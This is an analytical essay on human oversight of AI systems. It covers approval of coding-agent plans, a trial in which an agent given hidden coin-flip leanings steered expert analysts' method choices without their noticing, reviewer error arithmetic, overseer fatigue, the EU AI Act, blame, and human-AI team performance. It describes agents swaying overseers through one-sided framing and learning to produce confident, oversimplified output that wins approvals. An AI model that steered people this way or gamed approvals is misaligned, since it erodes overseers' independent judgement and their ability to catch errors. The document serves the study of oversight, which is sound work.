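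People can also approve whole plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and infers that they read plans carefully but approve single requests by reflex. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to object to than a command does. Still, plans suit people's knowledge better, since someone who can't judge a line of code can often judge an approach. Approving a plan doesn't cover actions that depart from it, so the agent also needs limits on what it can do.

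Some designers build those limits into the software. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, which restricts what its commands can reach, though Anthropic says that each new capability then needs configuring. Neely (2026), in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, describes a wealth manager whose agents work for up to ten days on a client's finances, such as planning how to fund a tax bill. The agents can't move money, sell assets or write to the client. An adviser reviews the plan, adjusts it and carries it out. These limits work even when the adviser is tired, but Neely points out that the adviser still receives a finished plan, with evidence and options that the agent has already selected and ranked.

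### The coin-flip trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much that preparation matters. Their randomized trial, published by Anthropic in October 2026, involved 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative.

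The cooperative sold advice to its members, and about 40% had signed up. Its board wanted to know whether to expand the service or end it. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth expanding, but the board hadn't defined productivity. The analysts had to make four choices before they could recommend anything:

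| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time at enrolled and other farms | Enrolled and other farms directly, adjusted for their differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | Farms by production |

Each choice was between two defensible options and could move the estimate by several percentage points. For every analyst and every choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour and whether it would lean towards expanding the service or ending it. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

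Across the four analytical choices, analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Usually, though, they hadn't taken a side, and the agent stated its view first on 77% of the choices. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But its leans on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The coin flips therefore seem to have influenced the board's decision through the choice of methods, although the researchers hadn't planned this analysis.

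Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices accurately. When explaining those choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A person can find someone else's argument convincing and adopt it, so they weren't necessarily deceiving themselves. But readers of their reports could not have known that a coin flip was behind the method.

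The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent may argue less firmly. The trial used only one task, with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Another 11 analysts chose to work without the agent, so they may have been more confident or more independent than the other 50, and comparing the two groups can't show what the agent changed. The 86% doesn't depend on that comparison, because the coin flips decided the agent's leanings.

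An agent that wasn't instructed to take sides also favored some options, picking the same five in 91% of runs, so the instruction matters less than it might seem.

### Choices with no right answer

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the term "over-reliance" makes no sense when neither option is wrong. In such cases, no one can calibrate the agent's confidence, give outcome feedback or decide which cases a person should handle. An analyst might reasonably say that if both methods are sound, following the agent has no downside and saves an hour.

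A sound method can still settle a question of values. Suppose the cooperative has ten farms. One grows three-quarters of the crop, and its yield rises by 1%. The other nine grow the rest, and their yields rise by 6%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 5.5% and the service passes the board's test. If farms count by production, the gain is 2.25% and it fails. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the cooperative exists to help its members or to grow more food. The board would probably want to decide that itself.

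Turner (2026), a working data scientist, similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice those choices. The problem gets worse when many analysts use the same agent. Experts have different leanings, so a second analyst might have weighted the farms differently and disputed the first one's choice. If both use an agent that nearly always makes the same choices, that dispute may never happen.

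According to KIberblick, the researchers suggest that agents could point out decisions as they work, make the best case for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. They also suggest that experts could state their assumptions aloud, and that organizations should stop treating a signature as proof of independent judgement, decide which choices really need such judgement, and allow time for it. Turner would instruct the agent to list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

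Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something close to these remedies. They asked 48 people for their belief about a question in data analysis, showed them an AI's results and asked again. Some saw one analysis with an extreme result. Others saw three or nine analyses that made different defensible choices. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the extreme result:

weight given to the AI = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

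For example, someone who first expects an effect of 2%, sees the AI report 10% and settles on 8% has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's result, which is a weight of 0.75. People who saw several analyses gave the extreme result less weight and ended closer to the middle of the possible results. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative on their own, so advice to "think of other options" would probably fail without a display like this. Seeing several analyses took more mental effort, and nine helped little more than three. The experiment supports showing alternatives after the work is finished, but it did not test an agent that argued for one side.

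### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less she knows about what is happening, so she is least prepared when the machine fails. Agents also present the user with a lot of dense information and frequent requests, and she has to supervise them while doing her own work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people respond with shortcuts, such as trusting fluent explanations or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

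They also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well and train it to get more of them. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careful review even harder. The permission figures show how weak this signal can be. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous. If ordinary users miss the same share of these as Anthropic's testers did, and approve 97% of all requests, then about 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous. That is close to the original 1%, so approval gives the developer almost no information about whether a command was safe.

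The proposed remedies cover both the software and the workplace. Some use cognitive forcing, such as asking the person "what would change your mind?" before a serious decision. The agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it, and software could check whatever doesn't need judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the task without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also avoid assigning approvals to anyone who benefits from them.

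The fall from 17% to 5% shows that attention wears down within a session, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. That would require evidence from people working without the AI. The coin-flip trial shows that experts can defer within their first hour on a task, before any skill has had time to fade. The agent's one-sided presentation is therefore at least as urgent a problem as fatigue.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) looks for longer-term effects in 669 software developers by comparing their work before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, as Mitchell and colleagues would predict, but so did those of 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the decline better than agents do, and also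 reports small improvements in testing. However, developers in projects without visible agents may still have used AI privately, and looser reviews are a change in habits rather than skill. The study is still the most direct test here of whether agents make reviewers careless, and its results don't support that claim.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. They accept that better tools would help, but not that tools can eliminate fatigue. They also doubt that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

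The extra friction they propose has drawbacks. Cognitive forcing has had mixed results with single pieces of advice, and both the side panel and the display of alternatives made people work harder. Adding friction to every request would probably increase approval fatigue. It makes more sense to combine friction at a few important choices with automatic checks on routine commands, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

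An employer can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to measure performance. Staff might then learn to look for planted errors rather than real ones.

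## People as a safeguard against AI errors

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but stopping an AI's mistakes takes more than attention. The reviewer has to notice that an output is wrong, know or be able to find the right answer, and have the power to change the outcome. She also has to leave correct outputs alone, which matters more as the AI improves.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

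Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every case, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct outputs:

| | Cases | Cases she changes | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| AI right | 9,800 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 178 | 218 |

She fixes 80 errors and adds 98, so the total rises from 200 to 218. At that rate of wrong reversals, she has to catch more than 49% of the AI's errors to do any good. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, and she catches a share c of the errors and reverses a share r of the correct outputs, she reduces errors only if:

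c × e > r × (1 − e)

With r fixed at 1%, the catch rate she needs depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI errors per 10,000 cases | Share she must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 500 | 19% |
| 200 | 49% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 50 | impossible |

This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If each AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong reversal, she only has to catch about 5% of the 200 to prevent as much harm as she causes. A hospital might reasonably accept 98 unnecessary second tests to find 80 missed cancers.

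The AI's error rate can also change suddenly. Suppose a fault makes the system wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases. The same reviewer then fixes 800 errors and adds 80, leaving 1,280. She adds a net 18 errors to an ordinary batch and removes a net 720 from a faulty one, so she reduces total errors if more than about one batch in 41 is faulty. This is probably the best argument for a human safeguard, but it assumes that she still catches 40% of the errors when the system is faulty.

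### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Evidence that people can guard against AI errors comes from a fault in software used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, the software scored reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using government records to predict whether the authorities would later remove a child from home, or whether someone would report the child again. Hotline staff saw the score and decided whether the county should investigate. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, they needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

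The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right.

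The software flagged some reports as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the software understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported their judgement, as the county opened a case for the family more than half the time when staff had investigated a report with too low a score, compared with 15% for other reports in that range.

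The staff used the software's score as one piece of evidence among several, as the county intended. After the software arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that met its threshold for a flag, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. Staff still investigated more than half of the reports flagged by mistake, though some probably deserved it because of what the caller had said. Staff don't seem to have discovered the fault itself, but they didn't need to, because someone who reads a family's file can see a long history of earlier reports whether or not the software counted it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access to the original records was a key reason for the result. Another likely reason is that staff had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. The study can't show whether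 people hired later, without that experience, would have done as well.

### Physicians and a failing AI

Physicians and medical students did much worse in an experiment that simulated a breakdown. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its advice so that accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0% in the following sets of ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

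Half the participants saw the advice before the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. The researchers had chosen sets of similar difficulty, and the group that answered before seeing the advice had about the same initial accuracy throughout. The bad advice therefore led people to give up correct answers. Having people answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, brought no overall benefit. In the last ten recordings, that group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first.

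Few participants realized that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it without prompting, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

All the advice in the last ten recordings was wrong, so participants avoided 58% of the AI's errors there, more than the 40% in the example above. But they also rejected good advice. In the first ten recordings, the AI was right nine times, and the participants' accuracy of 81% means that they rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. Even at 10%, such a reviewer would add 980 errors to the 10,000 cases in the example.

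Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants working with a reliable AI did no better than the AI alone, and those working with an unreliable one were less accurate than they were without it.

One explanation, which Schlicker and colleagues offer tentatively, is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell faster than trust in the system, even though the answers did not get worse. Participants were not told which answers were correct, so those who kept disagreeing with the AI had to guess which of them was wrong, and only the AI came with a figure of 96%.

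Only 11 of the "physicians" were experienced doctors. Another 19 were doctors in training, and 18 were final-year medical students. Experience made no measurable difference, but the study could easily have missed one with so few experienced doctors. Participants also had no patient to examine, and real software rarely goes from 90% accuracy to 0% in 40 cases. A slower or more erratic decline might be even harder to notice.

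The hotline staff had evidence that the fault hadn't affected, whereas Schlicker's participants had to judge the same recording as the AI. The hotline's errors were also mostly small, and nobody had told staff that the score was the answer. These differences suggest that a reviewer needs a separate source of information more than an instruction to think first. A hospital could provide that information by letting the reviewer examine the patient or see the other test results before deciding.

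### Whose mistake it is

A reviewer may notice an error and still correct only part of it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the mark was wrong. The fair mark was 8 in some cases and 2 in others, so the 5 was either too harsh or too generous. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an algorithm and asked each teacher for a new mark.

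| Existing mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's mark | Average distance from the fair mark, algorithm's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Leaving the 5 unchanged would have meant a distance of 3. When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. Their distance was then 0.30 points (22%) larger, after adjustment for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

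The label had an effect, but it was smaller than the general failure to correct the mark. Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair one, which they could have worked out by counting items on a list. Replacing every AI with a careful human assistant would therefore leave most of the problem in place. Earlier evidence on the label is mixed. The Danish physicians who diagnosed urinary infections gave evidence *less* weight when they thought it came from an AI, so a reviewer who trusts AI too much in one job may trust it too little in another.

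Goulas and colleagues attribute the result mainly to teachers seeing a harsh algorithm as competent. This explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers asked about competence only after teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague, whether the mark was harsh or generous. The label had a clear effect among younger teachers, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology, but not among their counterparts. The differences between these groups were uncertain, but the result gives employers no reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology make the best reviewers.

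Reviewers may also put in less effort when the AI's prediction is confident, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found in an online fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026). This saves time when confident predictions are nearly always right, but the AI's most confident mistakes then get the least scrutiny. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) adds that reviewers' own beliefs affect their judgements even on tasks with a clear right answer, and recommends measuring those beliefs and choosing a varied group of reviewers.

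### Less practice for the hardest work

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but real reviewers do the job for years. If Bainbridge's 1983 argument about the ironies of automation, described above, is right, they will get worse at it for lack of practice. Bainbridge also argued that people are left with the hardest work, because designers automate the tasks they can specify, which are mostly routine, and leave the rest to the operator.

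Monitoring a machine is hard. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if a company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, the operator may be unable to judge whether it is doing the job well.

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in the examinations they still did without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients.

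That is a fall of about a fifth within months, among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had just got used to waiting for prompts. Either way, the effect would be the same for a patient examined while the AI is out of order. Although the study didn't measure how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes, it did measure how well they work without AI, which they must do when the system fails.

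Schlicker and colleagues suggest that requiring doctors to answer before they see the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing, may preserve their skills, though it takes longer. This would be a reason to use it even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand. But nobody has yet shown that it preserves skills, and a hospital could give doctors the same practice by switching the AI off for some cases.

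### Three months of checking a tutor's conversations

Reviewers can also lose interest. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months. Alongside their teaching, the tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Every week, each tutor read at least five completed conversations and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

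This was a light workload that the tutors mostly found manageable, and they were free to do it in their own way. But they called it "boring" and "tedious", and over the term they brought it up less and less at their weekly meetings. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check its quality first, and the feedback led to only one change to the assistant.

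Tutors were also unsure what they were supposed to correct. One realized they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Reviewers can't reliably notice errors if nobody has settled what counts as an error, and adding reviewers would then mostly add disagreement.

In week nine, the researchers changed the software and rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback. Tutors could now filter conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other and message students. The filter made the work less monotonous, and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community. Most also rated their mastery of the task higher. But the tutors still didn't know whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can fix this unless feedback regularly changes the system.

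The study measured how the tutors felt about the work but didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it can't show that bored tutors made worse reviewers. With eight participants, it also can't show how common their complaints are. But it does raise doubts about employers' common practice of helping reviewers by giving them less to review, since these tutors had little to review and still found it pointless.

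Some reviewers use AI to do their reviewing. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to grade ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A company that only counts completed reviews would not notice, since the reviews still arrive on time under a person's name.

### What European law requires

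The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI, which includes many systems used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable the people assigned to this task, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

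- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

*EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains that the organization using the system also has a duty, under Article 26(2), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

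Article 14 does not yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as those above, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

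An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced the delay and lists late technical standards among the reasons. These standards are meant to explain in detail how providers can comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The law also relaxed organizations' duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge.

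There is little evidence that one overseer can do everything on the Article 14 list. Overriding a single output seems realistic, since the hotline staff did it even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Detecting a malfunction seems much less realistic. When the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, only one in eight of Schlicker's participants mentioned a malfunction without prompting. Awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors.

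Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, even though the bias arises at the organization that uses the system. Workload and time pressure there may matter more than anything on the screen. The duty will also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and many decisions have no clear right answer. They propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and users be accountable for following it. The delay gives the standards bodies time to take up this proposal.

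Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

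A second reviewer helps only if wrong reversals do little harm. Suppose two people with the same abilities as the reviewer in the example check all 10,000 cases independently, and an objection from either one reverses the output. Together they catch 64% of the AI's errors, or 128, but they also reverse about 2% of its correct outputs, or 195. Errors rise to 267, compared with 218 for one reviewer and 200 for none. For face recognition, the second reviewer could still be worthwhile, because failing to act on 195 true matches may be better than detaining 128 innocent people. For ordinary decisions in which both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, adding one would make things worse.

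### Who takes the blame

A law that names a person as the safeguard also makes that person an obvious target for blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if that operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

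In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly to blame. But Uber had put one person in a car that rarely needed help, and had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own software was driving. Bainbridge's point about attention had been published 35 years earlier, so Uber could have foreseen that a lone driver's attention would lapse.

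There is still a case for giving overseers some responsibility. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias, so a reviewer who can never be blamed might check less carefully. Elish objects to responsibility without control. Faas and colleagues similarly warn that overseers can end up responsible for outcomes they couldn't effectively influence if they lack knowledge of the system, power over it, or the attention and motivation to use that power. An employer could reasonably hold a hotline worker to account for ignoring a family's file, because she could have opened it. Blaming a doctor for missing a slow decline in the hospital's software is much harder to justify, because she sees only a small part of its output.

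### Monitoring the whole system

Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share the accountability and monitor the software themselves, since they can see patterns across thousands of cases that no single doctor could. Suppose software normally flags 10% of recordings as abnormal and a fault cuts this to 5%. A doctor who hears 20 recordings a day expects two flags and gets one, which is within normal daily variation. A hospital that processes 2,000 recordings expects about 200 flags, give or take about 13 by chance. If it gets 100, almost certainly either the software is faulty or the patients have changed.

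Counting the recordings an AI flags as abnormal would not catch every fault. In the last ten recordings of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, the AI classified five normal sounds as abnormal and five abnormal sounds as normal, so it flagged the right number of recordings but got all ten wrong.

The hospital could also count how often doctors disagree with the software. The published results imply that participants disagreed with the AI on at most 29% of the first ten recordings and on 58% of the last ten. Few of them recognized that the system was failing, but someone with access to everyone's answers could have seen that disagreement had doubled. Doctors' disagreements can therefore warn the hospital of a failure that the doctors themselves don't recognize. This works only if doctors keep forming their own opinions, because they will disagree less if they start to copy the software.

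Recordings with known diagnoses provide a more direct check. If the software normally gets 48 of 50 stored recordings right and one morning gets 30, the hospital can switch it off before it advises on any patients. This test wouldn't reveal a broken microphone on a ward or a new kind of patient, since neither affects the stored recordings. The hospital would also have to track what happens to real patients.

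Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that organizations should also pay attention to relationships among the people around the software. A doctor who mentions an odd result to colleagues may learn that three of them have had the same one, and a developer who visits the ward may recognize the cause. Banks worries that confident answers from AI will discourage professionals from asking each other for advice, which would remove one way they notice such patterns. Banks draws on sociology and does not test any particular arrangement, but one part of the argument is easy to put into practice. A hospital can give its staff someone to report odd results to and tell them what came of each report, as the tutors would have liked for their feedback.

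## How partnerships compare with full automation

A reviewer who reverses too many of the AI's correct outputs does more harm than good, so full automation can be better. To find out whether it is, an organization has to know how the AI would have done alone on the same cases, which most studies of people working with AI don't measure.

### Testing all three options

A fair test has three arms: people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI, all on the same cases with the same scoring. A hospital that leaves out the AI-only arm can find augmentation (the partnership beats people alone) but not synergy (it beats both people alone and the AI alone), so it may never learn that the software alone would have done even better.

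Each arm of the comparison can mislead. People working without the AI should still have whatever they normally use, such as reference books or older software. The AI working alone should be the same model the partnership uses, because otherwise the test partly compares two models. The AI-alone arm can also include hidden human work. In most medical trials the AI receives a written case, so somebody has already questioned the patient, ordered tests and decided what to record. A high score on such cases shows that the AI can reason from good notes, but not that it could have produced them.

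### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments and supplied 370 comparisons. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the scale Berger and colleagues later used on the same studies:

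| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone (augmentation) | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better one alone (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

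If scores typically vary by 10 points, the first two rows mean that people with AI scored about 6 points higher than people alone, but about 2 points lower than people or AI alone, whichever did better. The first figure may be too high, because there were signs that journals preferred studies in which AI helped people. There were no such signs for the second figure.

The averages hide a sharp split. When people were better than the AI, working together usually beat both. When the AI was better, adding people usually made the results worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from a single set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, show the difference:

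| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Limit if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows how well the team would do if it picked the right answer whenever either partner had it. People came fairly close to that limit on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, they would have done better by copying the AI every time.

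Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, whereas someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. The experiments didn't test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that a team performs at the average of its members, because an average could not have reached 90% on the birds.

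A partnership can improve people's performance and still do worse than full automation. In the same studies, when the AI alone outperformed people alone, people gained more than usual from working with it (g = 0.74) but still finished 0.54 behind it. They closed roughly a little over half of the gap. An employer who looked only at the improvement in staff performance would therefore see larger gains than usual in cases where the AI would have done better alone.

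### Decisions and creation

The type of task mattered too. Working as a team reduced performance on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Teams did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks when people produced something open-ended, such as text or an image, but the gain on creation could be due to chance because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved such tasks.

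A likely reason is that creative work is easier to divide between a person and an AI. A designer may have the idea for a picture and leave the AI to fill in the details. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned different parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but it is very weak evidence because it comes from only four comparisons.

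These results come from tasks that researchers chose, which may not resemble those in ordinary workplaces. The studies also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Göndöcs, Horváth and Dörfler, in *Uncovering the dynamics of human-AI hybrid performance*, identified 24 factors that affect how well people and AI perform together, many of which affect one another.

### What stronger AI does to the split

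Most of the AI in these experiments was weak by today's standards. If the split still holds, better AI should make synergy rarer, because the AI will outperform people on more tasks. People would also have fewer AI mistakes to correct, but wrongly overruling the AI would do as much harm as before.

But people may also learn to use AI better, and newer AI can explain its output and answer questions. The evidence from the end of the period was mildly encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

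The improvement doesn't seem to have continued. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update covering only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, yielding 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments the loss shrank to −0.20, so the results don't establish that synergy has become rarer since 2023.

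Synergy was higher in studies where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. This agrees with the earlier hint, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and these studies may have differed from the others in other ways.

Only 54 of the update's 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the rest can't show how a partnership compares with full automation. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organizations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomized experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

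### Physicians with AI and AI without physicians

Everett and colleagues' diagnosis trial, in which an AI gave its analysis either before or after the physician's, compared physicians alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The human baseline was the physicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's. For the AI alone, the researchers scored 30 of the answers it had given before seeing a physician's. Physicians alone averaged 75%, the AI alone 87%, and physicians with AI 82% or 85%, depending on who went first. The partnerships scored higher than physicians alone, which is augmentation, but showed no sign of synergy because they did not outscore the AI alone. The trial was too small to tell whether the partnerships and the AI alone differed in performance.

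Still, the result was much better than in the 2024 trial of 50 physicians, where an ordinary chatbot hardly improved physicians' scores on the same cases. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design. Familiarity with generative AI may also have helped, since 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used it, compared with 8% in the later one.

A trial of treatment decisions had a similar outcome. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that a chatbot alone outperformed doctors who used the internet and medical references, and that doctors who used the chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone. According to the preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the trial included 92 physicians but scored only 25 answers from the chatbot alone, so a modest difference between the chatbot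 and the doctors using it could easily have gone unnoticed.

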